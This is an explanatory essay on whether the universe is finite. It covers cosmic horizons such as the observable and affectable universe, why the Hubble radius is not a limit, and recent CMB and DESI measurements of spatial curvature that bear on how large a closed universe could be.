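# Is the universe finite? What cosmology can show, and which "universe" limits computation and civilisation

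## What "universe" can refer to

In its ordinary sense, "universe" means everything that exists, including all of space and time. Cosmology studies the universe as a whole. Cosmologists have a well-tested account of its history, in which space has been expanding for about 13.8 billion years from a hot, dense state, the Big Bang, but they have no comparable account of its size. Because light has had only that long to travel, telescopes can observe only a limited region around the Earth, and anything said about what lies outside that region is inference.

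Someone who asks whether the universe is finite may be asking about the part visible from Earth, which is certainly finite, or about the whole universe, meaning all of space connected with ours, which may or may not be. A third, smaller region consists of the places that a signal sent today could ever reach. The differences matter because physicists and philosophers often use "the universe" as an upper limit on how much computation could ever take place, how far a civilisation could spread, and how much value the future could hold. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) complains that many discussions confuse these limits and assume that the observable universe sets all of them. He sorts them into nine concentric spheres around the Earth, six of which are worth knowing by name or number.

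### Expansion and two kinds of distance

Galaxies outside our own small group are moving away from us, and one twice as distant recedes twice as fast. Astronomers write this as v = HD, where v is the recession velocity, D the distance and H the Hubble parameter, the rate of expansion. Marks on a stretching rubber band behave the same way. Each mark moves away from all the others, and none of them is the centre.

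The scale factor, a(t), gives cosmic distances at time t relative to today. It is 1 now and was close to 0 just after the Big Bang. When it was 0.5, remote galaxies were half as far apart as they are today. Light stretches with space, so light emitted when a was 0.5 arrives with its wavelength doubled. Astronomers call this stretching redshift, z, and 1 + z = 1/a, where a is the scale factor when the light was emitted. Atoms, planets and galaxies do not grow, because internal forces hold them together.

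Expansion makes distance ambiguous. Proper distance is what a chain of rulers laid end to end at one moment would measure. Comoving distance is proper distance divided by the scale factor a, which removes the effect of expansion. A galaxy now 10 billion light-years away was at a proper distance of 5 billion light-years when a was 0.5, but its comoving distance has stayed close to 10 billion, changing only through the galaxy's local motion. Since a is 1 today, comoving distances equal present-day proper distances. All the radii below are comoving.

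Light always passes nearby objects at speed c. Measured against the comoving grid, though, it covers c/a per year: a lot when space was small, less and less as space grows. Adding up its progress gives the formula behind every horizon in cosmology:

comoving distance covered = ∫ c dt / a(t)

To evaluate it one needs a(t), which depends on what space contains. Under the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, the contents are matter (most of it dark), a little radiation, and dark energy of constant density, which makes the expansion accelerate. With Ord's values, and taking space to be flat, the expansion rate obeys

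H² = H₀² (0.692 + 0.308/a³ + 0.000098/a⁴)

where the terms stand for dark energy, matter and radiation, and H₀, the present rate, is 1 divided by 14.4 billion years. No neat formula for a(t) comes out of this, but a spreadsheet can do the sum, and Ord explains how to set one up.

The last term to define is the light cone. The future light cone of an event, such as a radio transmission from Earth this afternoon, contains every place and time that light from the event, or anything slower, could reach. The event's past light cone contains every place and time from which light could have reached it.

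### The regions and their radii

Integrating from the Big Bang to today gives 46.4 billion light-years, the radius of the observable universe, whose boundary cosmologists call the particle horizon. The radius is larger than the 13.8 billion light-years that light would cover in 13.8 billion years without expansion, because the space a ray has already crossed keeps stretching behind it. In a simplified universe containing only matter, the scale factor a grows as t to the power 2/3, and the integral is exactly three times the age of the universe multiplied by c, which would be 41.4 billion light-years for ours. The real mixture of contents gives somewhat more.

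Telescopes can't see quite as far as this figure, because the universe was opaque for its first 380,000 years, time enough for light to have covered nearly a billion comoving light-years. The most distant light they detect, the cosmic microwave background, comes from about 45 billion light-years away. Neutrinos or gravitational waves might one day carry information from the remaining distance. The figure also counts only the distance light could have travelled since inflation, a burst of much faster expansion that many cosmologists place before the hot Big Bang. Davis and Lineweaver note in *Expanding Confusion*, their catalogue of mistakes about cosmic expansion, that the true distance to the particle horizon is hard to state because nobody knows how long inflation lasted.

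The same integral, taken from today to the infinite future, gives 16.5 billion light-years. Ord calls the region inside this radius the affectable universe, and its boundary is the event horizon. A light ray that travels forever covers only a finite stretch of the grid because the expansion is accelerating. In the toy universe of pure matter, the forward integral grows without limit, and a light ray eventually passes every galaxy. In our universe, if dark energy stays constant, distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years. The ray will then cover half as much of the grid in each such period as in the one before, so the total is finite. Its proper distance from Earth still grows without bound, but it never reaches galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light-years away.

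Textbooks usually define the event horizon as the distance beyond which events happening now will never be visible from here. By symmetry, it is also the farthest distance a signal sent from here now could ever reach. Ord thinks the definition in terms of what we can see, which is natural for observers, has kept cosmologists from noticing how much the boundary matters. He says the region inside it had, to his knowledge, no official name before he proposed one.

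The two radii add up to 62.9 billion light-years, and the sum is no accident. Both come from one integrand, and the present moment is merely where the integral is cut:

∫ from 0 to now + ∫ from now to ∞ = ∫ from 0 to ∞

46.4 + 16.5 = 62.9

A light ray released at the Big Bang and passing Earth today has covered 46.4 billion light-years, the current radius of the observable universe, and can cover another 16.5 billion, the current radius of the affectable universe. The two radii change over time, but their sum stays constant. When the universe was a billion years old, the observable radius was 19.3 billion light-years and the affectable radius 43.6 billion; at about 4.1 billion years they were equal. At present, the observable radius grows by roughly one light-year every year, and the affectable radius shrinks by the same amount.

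An observer who stayed here forever would see the observable universe grow towards a radius of 62.9 billion light-years. Cosmologists call this radius the future visibility limit, and Ord calls the region within it the eventually observable universe. The observer would still see only part of each distant galaxy's history. For a galaxy halfway to the limit, that part is its first 4.1 billion years, seen in light that grows dimmer and redder as events there appear to slow to a standstill.

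An observer can also see further by travelling. One who moved to the Virgo cluster, 50 million light-years away, could eventually see 50 million light-years further in that direction. The limit is 79.4 billion light-years, reached by travelling at nearly the speed of light to the edge of the affectable universe, 16.5 billion light-years away, and seeing 62.9 billion light-years from there. Ord calls the region within that limit the ultimately observable universe, and had never seen it discussed anywhere. No single traveller could see all of it, since each has to choose a direction. A traveller who wants to come home can go only about 8.2 billion light-years, because the outward and return legs have to share the 16.5 billion light-years of progress that remain.

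| Region | Radius (billion light-years) | Volume compared with the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest point of return | 8.2 | 0.6% |
| Hubble radius | 14.4 | 3% |
| Affectable universe | 16.5 | 4.5% |
| Observable universe | 46.4 | 100% |
| Eventually observable universe | 62.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ultimately observable universe | 79.4 | 5 times |

Volume grows as the cube of the radius, so these regions differ more in volume than in radius. The affectable universe has a little over a third of the observable universe's radius, but only about 4.5% of its volume, since (16.5/46.4)³ ≈ 0.045. Astronomers can see about 22 times as much of the universe as anyone starting from here could ever influence. Treating the whole observable universe as material available to a civilisation overestimates the supply by that factor, even before any assumptions about engineering.

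### Why the Hubble radius is not a limit

The table includes the Hubble radius mainly because writers often mistake it for one of the other distances there. It is the distance c/H at which, by v = HD, galaxies recede at exactly the speed of light. A galaxy beyond it, more than 14.4 billion light-years away, recedes faster than light, but that alone does not prevent signals from passing between the galaxy and us. The mistake is to conclude that it does because nothing outruns light. Davis and Lineweaver's appendix quotes 25 passages that make or invite this kind of error, most of them by physicists and astronomers. In a popular book from 1978, galaxies vanish from view once their recession reaches the speed of light. A 1999 research paper on the far future of life treats everything now beyond the Hubble radius as permanently unobservable.

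Galaxies that are far enough apart recede from each other faster than light, and this breaks no physical law. Special relativity forbids anything from overtaking a light ray, but it doesn't limit how quickly the space between two distant galaxies can stretch. Each galaxy is more or less at rest in its own surroundings.

The error comes in the next step, which treats the Hubble radius as fixed. The velocity relative to Earth of a photon heading towards us from just outside that radius is the recession velocity at its location minus c, so at first it moves away from us. But H is falling, so the Hubble radius, c/H, is growing. *The Expanding Universe* (Davis 2025) explains that H falls even though the expansion is accelerating, because H is the growth rate of the scale factor divided by the scale factor itself, and the scale factor increases faster. If the Hubble radius moves outwards faster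 than the photon does, it overtakes the photon, which is then in a region receding more slowly than light and begins to approach us. The galaxy that emitted the photon may never be inside the Hubble radius.

This is common. All the light reaching us now that was emitted in the universe's first five billion years or so initially moved away from us. Davis and Lineweaver calculate that the matter that released the microwave background was receding at 58 times the speed of light at the time, and is now receding at 3.2 times the speed of light. Any galaxy with a redshift above about 1.46 is currently receding faster than light, and astronomers have photographed many of them.

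An outgoing signal is easier to follow on the comoving grid, where a galaxy now 15 billion light-years away stays at a fixed distance. A signal sent today can eventually travel 16.5 billion light-years on this grid, so it will reach the galaxy. In proper distance, the galaxy is receding from Earth faster than c, but the signal can catch it because the signal also recedes faster than c once there is enough expanding space behind it.

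The affectable radius is a weighted average of all the values the Hubble radius, c/H, will take from now on. It equals the integral of c/(a²H) over the scale factor a, from a = 1 today to infinity, and the weights 1/a² integrate to 1 over that range. The Hubble radius will grow from 14.4 billion light-years today towards 17.3 billion as matter thins out and dark energy alone sets the expansion rate. The average must therefore lie between these values, and it is 16.5 billion light-years.

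If H were constant, the radii would coincide, which may partly explain how the confusion began. Davis and Lineweaver point out that the once popular steady-state theory had that kind of expansion. Loose vocabulary also helps the confusion persist. *Stochastic Processes in Mesoscale Physics and the Early Universe* (2023) describes the Hubble radius as "often (confusingly) called the horizon", and explains that it determines whether two observers can communicate within the next Hubble time, 1/H. In a universe full of ordinary matter or radiation, the Hubble radius is also roughly the size of the particle horizon, so people who work on early times can swap the terms without much harm. Today the difference matters more, because about a third of the affectable volume and 97% of the observable volume lie outside the Hubble radius.

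### Finite, edged and horizon-limited

People often discuss three ideas together when they talk about the size of the universe: that its volume is finite, that it has an edge, and that there is a limit to how far anyone can see or reach. None of them implies the others.

A space can be finite without having an edge. Einstein illustrates this in *Relativity* with a classic thought experiment, crediting Riemann and Helmholtz with the underlying geometry. Flat beings live on a surface and use measuring rods to lay out squares. If the surface is a plane, they can do this forever, because their world is infinite. If it is a sphere, they eventually run out of room, because its area is finite, but they never reach an edge. Three-dimensional space can close up in the same way. Its volume is then 2π²R³, where R is the radius of curvature, and a traveller who kept going straight would in principle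 return to the starting point. Einstein's 1917 model was of this type. Its radius of curvature was only about ten million light-years, according to *Cosmology and Science Education* (2012).

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *Could the Universe Be Finite?* (Nautilus, 2023) that a finite universe has either an edge or a closed topology, meaning that space connects back to itself. Theorists do study models with edges, he notes, but such models need extra assumptions about what happens to light or matter at the boundary, and no observations support those assumptions. Cosmologists strongly suspect that there is no edge. If they are right, space either closes on itself or goes on forever, and both possibilities are compatible with everything said so far about horizons.

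A horizon is different because it is defined relative to an observer at a particular place and time, and nothing physical marks its location. Astronomers in the Andromeda galaxy have a particle horizon centred on Andromeda, which takes in some galaxies hidden from Earth and leaves out others that are visible here. If space ended 46.4 billion light-years away in every direction, the Earth would be at the centre of everything, which is reason enough to doubt it. Whether an event horizon exists depends on how a(t) behaves in the long run, not on how much space there is, so even an infinite universe can have one. A closed universe might be so large that its inhabitants see only a small part of it, or small enough for light to have gone all the way round, in which case the sphere of 46.4 billion light-years would contain some places more than once.

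Statements about the early universe often don't specify whether they mean all of space or only the observable part. When cosmologists say the universe was once the size of a grapefruit, they mean the part we can observe now, as Scientific American's *Misconceptions about the Big Bang* explains. The rest of space also existed then and was just as hot and dense. If space is infinite now, it was infinite then too, because shrinking an infinite volume by any finite factor leaves it infinite.

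"Infinite" also has a loose use. *Cosmology and Science Education* observes that working cosmologists mostly leave aside the philosophical puzzles of actual infinity and treat an infinite universe as an indefinitely large one. This does no harm when fitting data, but it matters in an argument about total value or total numbers, because a universe a trillion times the volume of the observable part still gives a definite sum and an infinite one may not.

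### Wider and older uses of the word

Some writers use "universe" for the whole of spacetime, including the past and future. Whether the universe is finite then becomes two questions, because space could be finite while time runs on forever, or the reverse. Schwitzgebel treats them separately, asking first whether infinitely many galaxies like ours exist elsewhere at roughly the present time, and then whether infinitely many will exist in our future.

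Others use a broader term, "multiverse". Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, describes three kinds in Edge's *The Universe*, following his colleague Max Tegmark's numbering. Type I is ordinary space beyond the particle horizon, with more galaxies in it, so it is just the unseen part of the whole universe. Type II consists of separate bubbles formed during inflation, in which physical constants may take other values. Type III is the set of branching histories that appears in some readings of quantum mechanics. Type II bubbles are harder to classify if a universe is defined by connectedness because, according to the theory that predicts them, an inflating space lies between them and us.

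Lloyd argues mainly against the older habit of equating the universe with what astronomers can observe. He is right that the two differ, but he also treats the observations as implying that space is infinite, which they do not establish. Ord, working from the same standard model, leaves open whether space is infinite or wraps around on itself. People still equate the universe with its observable part when they make comparisons with "the number of atoms in the universe", since that number can be estimated only for the observable part.

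## Measurements of the curvature of space

Nobody can see past the particle horizon, but astronomers can measure the geometry of the space inside it, which is relevant to the size of the universe. Einstein's flat beings on a sphere could have learned that their world was curved without walking round it, by drawing a large enough triangle and adding up its angles. Cosmologists have done much the same with the largest triangle available to them, which has one corner at the Earth and the other two in the gas that released the cosmic microwave background (CMB). They find that space is flat to within a few parts in a thousand. Since 2025 several teams have also reported a slight open curvature, but the statistical significance is low enough that chance or a small error in the analysis could explain it.

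### Three geometries and one number

Averaged over hundreds of millions of light-years, the universe looks much the same in every place and direction. If all of space is like that, its curvature is the same everywhere, and it has one of three geometries. In flat space, Euclid's geometry holds: the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and parallel lines stay the same distance apart. Closed space is the three-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a sphere. The angles of a triangle there add up to more than 180 degrees, lines that start out parallel converge, and a circle of radius r has a circumference smaller than 2πr, equal to 2πR sin(r/R), where R is the radius of curvature. In open space, whose two-dimensional counterpart is shaped like a saddle, the angles add up to less than 180 degrees, lines that start out parallel move apart, and the circumference is larger than 2πr, equal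 to 2πR sinh(r/R).

The length R is the radius of curvature. In any curved space, a region much smaller than R looks flat, as the Earth does to someone standing in a field.

In general relativity, the density of matter and energy decides between the three. For a given expansion rate there is a critical density, at present equivalent to about five hydrogen atoms per cubic metre, at which space is flat. A denser universe is closed and a thinner one is open. Cosmologists write Ωtot for the actual density divided by the critical one, and the curvature parameter is whatever is left over:

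Ωk = 1 − Ωtot

A closed universe therefore has a negative Ωk and an open one a positive Ωk. The signs can confuse readers of the research papers, because physicists also say that closed space has "positive curvature".

Curvature adds one term, Ωk/a², to the formula for the expansion rate in the previous section. The matter term increases faster than this as we look further back in time, so a curvature of a few thousandths today made no practical difference to the expansion when the CMB was emitted.

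To turn Ωk into a length, divide the Hubble radius by the square root of its size:

R = (c/H₀) / √|Ωk|

The Hubble radius c/H₀ is 14.4 billion light-years. If Ωk is 0.0027, one of the measured values below, its square root is 0.052, so R is about 277 billion light-years, or six times the radius of the observable universe. In such a space, the angles of a triangle with sides a billion light-years long would add up to about one arcsecond less than 180 degrees, and the observable universe would have roughly 0.6% more volume than a Euclidean sphere of the same radius.

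### How spots in the microwave background measure curvature

The early universe was opaque because a plasma filled it, and light and ordinary matter moved together as a single fluid. Patches that were slightly denser than average sent out sound waves, which travelled at a little under 58% of the speed of light. When the plasma cooled into transparent gas, the waves stopped. The farthest they could have travelled is the sound horizon. Physicists calculate it with the same integral as the other horizons, using the speed of sound in place of the speed of light, and get about 470 million comoving light-years. The waves left hot and cold spots of a characteristic size in the CMB, so physicists can use the spots as a ruler whose length they can calculate.

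They also know roughly how far away the ruler is, about 45 billion light-years. The angle it covers on the sky then depends on geometry. In flat space the angle is the ruler's length divided by the distance D. In closed space, light rays from the two ends of the ruler bend towards each other on the way here, and the ruler looks bigger:

angle = length / (R sin(D/R))

In open space, sinh replaces sin and the ruler looks smaller. For Ωk = 0.0027 the difference from flat space is about 0.4%.

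This angle is among the best measured quantities in cosmology. *SPT-3G D1* (Camphuis, Quan and colleagues, 2025) combines two seasons of observations from the South Pole Telescope with data from the Planck satellite, the Atacama Cosmology Telescope (ACT) in Chile and a galaxy survey. It puts the angle at 0.597 degrees, slightly more than the width of the full Moon, with an uncertainty of about two parts in ten thousand. If nothing else were uncertain, a measurement this precise would reveal an Ωk of little more than 0.0001.

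### Why the CMB is not enough

The distance to the spots is uncertain because it depends on the present expansion rate and on how much of the universe is matter, and cosmologists infer both largely from the CMB itself. If space is slightly closed, it magnifies the spots, but a lower expansion rate puts them farther away and makes them look smaller again. The two effects cancel, and the sky looks almost the same. Cosmologists call this the geometric degeneracy.

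The CMB alone can hardly distinguish a flat universe from a slightly curved one. Assuming flat space, Camphuis and colleagues' combined CMB data give a universe that is 32% matter and expands at 67 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years). In *Reanalyzing DESI DR1*, Chudaykin, Ivanov and Philcox (2025) let curvature vary in their own CMB fit and found Ωk = −0.010, with 35% matter and an expansion rate of 64.

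Breaking the tie requires a second ruler at a different distance. The same sound waves left a faint excess of galaxies at separations of about 480 million comoving light-years, a pattern called baryon acoustic oscillations (BAO). This ruler is slightly longer than the CMB one because ordinary matter kept moving for a while after the light began to travel freely. The best measurements come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which records spectra of up to 5,000 objects at a time on a four-metre telescope in Arizona. Its second data release covers more than 14 million galaxies and quasars.

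Astronomers can use the BAO ruler in two ways. Across the line of sight, its angular size gives a distance that includes the effect of curvature. Along the line of sight, the range of redshifts it spans gives the expansion rate H at that epoch. Integrating c/H over redshift gives a second distance that leaves out the effect of curvature, so any difference between the two distances is due to curvature.

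This test is weak on its own. From BAO alone, the DESI team found Ωk = 0.025 ± 0.041, a figure quoted by Wang, Mena and colleagues (2025) in *Do low-redshift observations open the doors to an open universe?*. But DESI also determines the matter fraction independently, and that settles the distance to the CMB. On a plot of curvature against expansion rate, the values allowed by the CMB and those allowed by DESI form two long strips that cross almost at right angles, and only the small patch where they cross fits both. Chudaykin and colleagues found that adding DESI's BAO distances to the CMB data cut the error on Ωk by a factor of 5.5.

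### The closed hint from Planck

Cosmologists quote these results as a best value plus or minus one standard error, written σ. If space were exactly flat, chance would produce a deviation of 2σ or more about one time in 22, and of 3σ or more about one time in 370. Experience suggests being more cautious than these odds imply, because a small unnoticed error in the analysis can look like a discovery.

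By 2000, measurements of hot and cold spots in the cosmic microwave background (CMB) had shown that space was flat to within about 10%. In 2018 the Planck team published far more precise results from a European satellite that had mapped the CMB over the whole sky. Using the temperature and polarisation patterns alone, they obtained a curvature parameter of Ωk = −0.044, with an error of about 0.016. If this value were correct, space would be closed, and the whole universe would have only about twenty times the volume of the observable part.

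The likely cause was gravitational lensing. Matter between the CMB and the Earth deflects the light slightly and blurs the pattern of spots. Planck's pattern was more blurred than the standard model predicted, and a closed universe, with its larger share of matter, blurs the pattern more. In a fit with free curvature, a negative Ωk could therefore account for blurring that might have had some other source, including a fault in the data processing. When the Planck team added a direct measurement of the lensing and BAO distances from earlier galaxy surveys, Ωk moved to 0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is consistent with flat space. Later processing of the satellite's data has also reduced the anomaly. Giarè, Lee and Di Valentino (2026), in *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies*, note that one standard analysis of the reprocessed data still gives a mild preference for closed space, while another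 is broadly compatible with flatness.

### The open hint since DESI

Newer results also hint at curvature, but towards an open universe once DESI data are included. Camphuis and colleagues' combination of the South Pole Telescope, ACT and Planck gives Ωk = −0.0085 ± 0.0048, which is on the closed side but less than 2σ from flat. Adding DESI changes the value to 0.0027 ± 0.0012, which they put at 2.5σ towards open. Without Planck's spectra, the South Pole Telescope, ACT and DESI together give 0.0051 ± 0.0017, or 3.0σ, the largest deviation in their curvature results.

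Other teams have analysed DESI's data differently and obtained similar results. Chudaykin and colleagues added the detailed clustering pattern of DESI's galaxies to the BAO distances, and their combinations with the CMB lie between 1.9σ and 2.4σ from flat, on the open side. Forero-Sánchez, Gil-Marín and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO*, compressed the clustering into a few numbers, allowed for the overlap between DESI's two data releases, and found a curvature parameter of 0.0028 ± 0.0011, about 2.4σ from flat. Giarè and colleagues combined all three CMB experiments with DESI and supernovae, and obtained 2.2σ. These results are not independent, because they all rely on the same DESI distances and mostly on the same CMB maps.

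| Analysis | Data | Dark energy | Ωk | Distance from flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planck team, 2018 | Planck spectra alone | constant | −0.044 (+0.018, −0.015) | over 3σ, closed |
| Planck team, 2018 | with lensing and older BAO | constant | 0.0007 ± 0.0019 | 0.4σ |
| Camphuis and colleagues | three CMB experiments | constant | −0.0085 ± 0.0048 | 1.8σ, closed |
| Camphuis and colleagues | the same with DESI | constant | 0.0027 ± 0.0012 | 2.5σ, open |
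| Chudaykin and colleagues | reprocessed Planck with DESI | constant | 0.0022 ± 0.0011 | 1.9σ, open |
| Forero-Sánchez and colleagues | Planck with DESI | constant | 0.0028 ± 0.0011 | 2.4σ, open |
| Giarè and colleagues | CMB, DESI, supernovae | constant | 0.0024 ± 0.0011 | 2.2σ, open |
| Forero-Sánchez and colleagues | Planck with DESI | evolving | 0.0001 (+0.0015, −0.0017) | 0.1σ |
| Giarè and colleagues | CMB, DESI, supernovae | evolving | 0.0008 to 0.0011, ± 0.0013 | 0.7σ to 0.9σ |

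The CMB alone gives a closed universe, but the CMB combined with DESI gives an open one. Camphuis and colleagues trace this to a disagreement between the two datasets that is not specific to curvature. If space is flat and dark energy constant, the CMB implies that 31.8% of the universe is matter, while DESI implies 29.8%. When a second measured quantity is included, the two disagree at 2.8σ. A positive Ωk, meaning open space, makes the CMB data compatible with less matter, so a fit in which curvature can vary moves towards open space. Other adjustments also reduce the disagreement. When the team kept curvature at zero and let the strength of lensing differ from its predicted value, an adjustment with no physical justification, the fit moved away from the standard model by 3.3σ. A deviation that appears in whichever parameter is allowed to vary is weak evidence for changing any one of them.

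The size of the hint also depends on the CMB likelihood, the software that converts maps of the sky into probabilities for the cosmological parameters. When Chudaykin and colleagues used a likelihood based on the reprocessed Planck data, their figure fell from 2.3σ to 1.9σ, and they concluded that the deviation was fully consistent with a statistical fluctuation. Camphuis and colleagues had used Planck's temperature data only for the larger spots and taken the smaller ones from the ground-based telescopes. They warn that including Planck's data on the smaller spots might weaken the preference for open space, since the excess blurring appears in those data. They also discuss the optical depth, which describes how much of the CMB scattered off gas after the first stars formed. A value of 0.09 would largely reconcile the CMB with DESI without curvature. Planck's polarisation data suggest a lower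 value, but only one satellite has measured the optical depth well.

All the positive results so far assume that the density of dark energy is constant, and this assumption affects them more than any other. When Forero-Sánchez and colleagues let the density change over time, their 2.4σ hint vanished, and Giarè and colleagues' fell below 1σ. Both curvature and changing dark energy alter how distance increases with redshift over the range that DESI covers, so the effect of one can look like the effect of the other. When Giarè and colleagues instead kept dark energy constant and let the neutrino masses and several properties of the early universe vary along with curvature, their hint that space is open stayed at about 2.2σ. Anyone who accepts the evidence that dark energy changes, which a later section covers, has no remaining reason to think that space is open.

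### Measuring curvature without the CMB

Measuring curvature without the CMB avoids the problems of analysing it. Wang and colleagues combined DESI with type Ia supernovae, exploding stars of nearly uniform brightness that serve as distance markers, and found an Ωk between 0.058 and 0.080 depending on the catalogue, roughly 2σ from flat. When they added the angle of the CMB spots, the preference for open space rose above 3σ, and above 5σ with one catalogue. The 5σ figure deserves little weight because it comes from a fit that leaves the density of ordinary matter almost unconstrained. This density affects the length of the ruler, and physicists know it from the abundances of the light elements that formed in the first minutes after the Big Bang. With that information included, the same catalogue gives an Ωk of 0.0048 ± 0.0030, about 1.6σ from flat, and the other two give values less than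 1σ from flat.

*Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, September 2026) also removes the assumption about dark energy. It uses no CMB data and no formula for how dark energy behaves, and requires only that the expansion rate change smoothly with time. The team reconstructed the expansion history from DESI's measurements along the line of sight, integrated it to predict distances, and attributed any mismatch with supernova distances to curvature. Three supernova catalogues gave Ωk of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.26, with errors of 0.10 to 0.15. Flat space lies about 2σ away in each case. Replacing DESI's expansion rates with rates from the ages of old galaxies gave similar values.

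Those numbers are about a hundred times larger than the ones in the table and can't be right as they stand. At Ωk = 0.22, the radius of curvature would be 31 billion light-years, smaller than the observable universe, and the CMB spots would look nearly 30% smaller than they would in flat space at the same distance. The method is useful as an independent check on the sign of Ωk, though even the sign is uncertain. When Turner and colleagues dropped the nearer supernovae to make both kinds of data cover the same range of distances, the errors grew, all three results came within about 1.3σ of flat, and one turned negative. They also cite a similar reconstruction by another group that weakly favours closed space, at −0.143 ± 0.085.

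### How large a closed universe would have to be

The simplest closed universe is a three-sphere, the space Einstein used in 1917. Its volume is 2π²R³, where R is the radius of curvature. A limit on how negative Ωk can be therefore also limits how small such a universe can be.

Start with the Planck team's 2018 result that included BAO, 0.0007 ± 0.0019. Two standard errors below the central value is −0.0031, roughly the edge of the 95% range. The square root of 0.0031 is 0.0557, so R is 14.4/0.0557, or about 259 billion light-years. Then:

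2π² × 259³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁸ cubic billion light-years

The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years and a volume of about 4.2 × 10⁵ (billion light-years)³. The whole universe would have about 800 times that volume, and a straight journey around it would be 1.6 trillion light-years long. In 2018 the best data were consistent with a finite universe of this size.

Whether −0.0031 is still allowed depends on the same assumptions as the hint of an open universe. If dark energy is constant, the combinations of CMB and DESI data centre on about 0.0025 with errors near 0.0011, which rules out −0.0031 at about 5σ. At 95% confidence, most of these combinations also exclude all or nearly all closed universes with measurable curvature. The CMB data without DESI still allow −0.0031, which is only about 1σ from their central value of −0.0085.

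The results differ when dark energy is allowed to evolve. In Forero-Sánchez and colleagues' fit, −0.0031 is just inside the 95% range, and the smallest three-sphere allowed has about 740 times the volume of the observable universe. Giarè and colleagues, who also used supernovae, put −0.0031 about 3σ from their central value, and their 95% limit implies a minimum volume at least 1,800 times that of the observable universe. A closed universe is therefore still possible, but if the CMB and DESI data are both sound, its volume is at least several hundred times that of the observable universe.

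### Why no measurement can show that space is exactly flat

Space is flat only if Ωk is exactly 0, and every measurement of Ωk has some error. The range of error around zero will always include slightly closed and slightly open spaces. Better measurements could one day show that space is curved, but if it is flat, they can confirm this only to a certain precision.

Even a perfect instrument could not measure the average curvature of space exactly, because matter is not spread perfectly evenly. The region inside our horizon may be slightly more or less dense than the average for all of space. Since density and curvature are linked, the curvature measured here would then differ slightly from the average. *How flat can you get?* (Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk, 2009) puts this difference at about 10⁻⁵ in Ωk. If the average Ωk is closer to zero than that, observers confined to one horizon cannot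 tell whether it is positive or negative.

They argue that the practical floor is higher still, near 10⁻⁴. An experiment that finds a value consistent with zero will tend to favour the simpler, flat model even when space is slightly curved. They simulated future surveys to see how often this would happen, and found that the risk of picking the wrong geometry was much greater than the surveys' nominal errors suggested. To exclude that risk, they recommend claiming curvature only at 5σ. Because a scatter of 10⁻⁵ is unavoidable, no amount of data could meet that standard for curvature below roughly 10⁻⁴. They forecast an error of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ for an ideal CMB experiment combined with a very large radio survey of galaxies. Today's errors are two to three times that.

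An Ωk of −10⁻⁴ corresponds to a three-sphere with a radius of curvature of 1.4 trillion light-years and a volume of about 140,000 observable universes. A larger three-sphere would still be finite, but no measurement of curvature could ever distinguish it from an infinite flat space.

### Comparing flat, open and closed by their probabilities

Measurement alone can't single out flatness, so some cosmologists use Bayesian model comparison to estimate how probable each geometry is, given the data. For each model, they calculate the probability of the observed data, averaged over all the values the model's free parameters might have taken. The ratio of two models' averages, called the Bayes factor, is the amount by which the data should shift the odds between them.

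The averaging penalises flexible models. A flat universe makes a definite prediction, while an open one spreads its bets over every positive Ωk. If most of those values fit badly, the open model scores poorly even when its best value fits well. For a model that contains the flat case as one of its possible values, the calculation reduces to a simple ratio:

Bayes factor for flat = (probability density at Ωk = 0 after the data) / (probability density at Ωk = 0 before the data)

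The odds depend on the denominator, the prior density at zero. Giarè and colleagues' result, 0.0024 ± 0.0011, is 2.2σ from zero. If we treat it as a bell curve, the density at zero after the data is about 34. If every value of Ωk from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the prior density is 1 and the odds are about 34 to 1 in favour of flat space. If the open model allowed only values up to 0.01, the prior density is 100 and the same measurement gives odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of open space.

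Vardanyan and colleagues knew this and used two priors. The "Astronomer's prior" treats all values of Ωk between −1 and 1 as equally likely. The "Curvature scale prior" makes each power of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 1 equally likely, because nobody knows the order of magnitude in advance. In 2009 they gave flat, open and closed space a probability of one third each and applied the CMB, BAO and supernova data of the time. They counted flat and open space as infinite, and reported that the probability of an infinite universe was between 67% and 98%, depending on the prior. We learn very little from the lower figure, because two of the three models were infinite and the probability was therefore 67% before any data were applied.

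Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk's second paper, *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size* (2011), extended the comparison to nine models by letting dark energy vary as well. The probability that space is flat was 98.6% with the first prior and 46.2% with the second. They then averaged over all nine models, weighting each by its probability, and found with 99% confidence that the whole universe holds at least 251 "Hubble spheres" under the more cautious prior. The paper defines a Hubble sphere as the volume inside the particle horizon, so in the terms used here the minimum is 251 observable universes.

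That number has been influential, but much of its size comes from averaging across the models. For the most flexible of the nine models alone, the same data and prior gave a minimum of 32. Including flat models, which count as infinite, raises the limit without adding information about how small a closed universe could be. The 2009 paper's minimum, which did not depend on the choice of prior, was about 5. Newer data have superseded all of these figures, as the second-to-last calculation showed, and that calculation did not require assigning a probability to infinite space.

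Averaging affects the measured curvature too. *Evaluating extensions to LCDM* (2024) applied the method to more recent CMB data. With curvature free, these data gave Ωk = −0.0148, about 1.3σ from zero, on the closed side. After averaging with the flat model, the estimate was within 1σ of zero and its error was about 30% smaller. Averaging this way is reasonable for someone who already gives exact flatness a substantial probability, as many cosmologists do because inflation predicts a curvature too small to detect. But someone arguing about whether space is infinite cannot take that probability for granted.

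### What each result would imply

If future surveys establish a negative Ωk, and the curvature is the same throughout space, then the whole universe is finite. This holds however space is connected, since every space of constant positive curvature has a finite volume of at most 2π²R³. Such a universe need not collapse. Older textbooks say that closed models must, but that rule applies only without dark energy. In our universe, the curvature term shrinks as space grows, and constant dark energy keeps the expansion going.

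A firmly positive Ωk would not prove that the universe is infinite. The simplest open and flat spaces are infinite, but others of both kinds connect back to themselves and have a finite volume. Vardanyan and colleagues assumed the simplest topology, on the grounds that searches for the others had found nothing, so their probabilities for an infinite universe are conditional on that assumption. Only closed curvature would settle the question by itself, by showing that the universe is finite.

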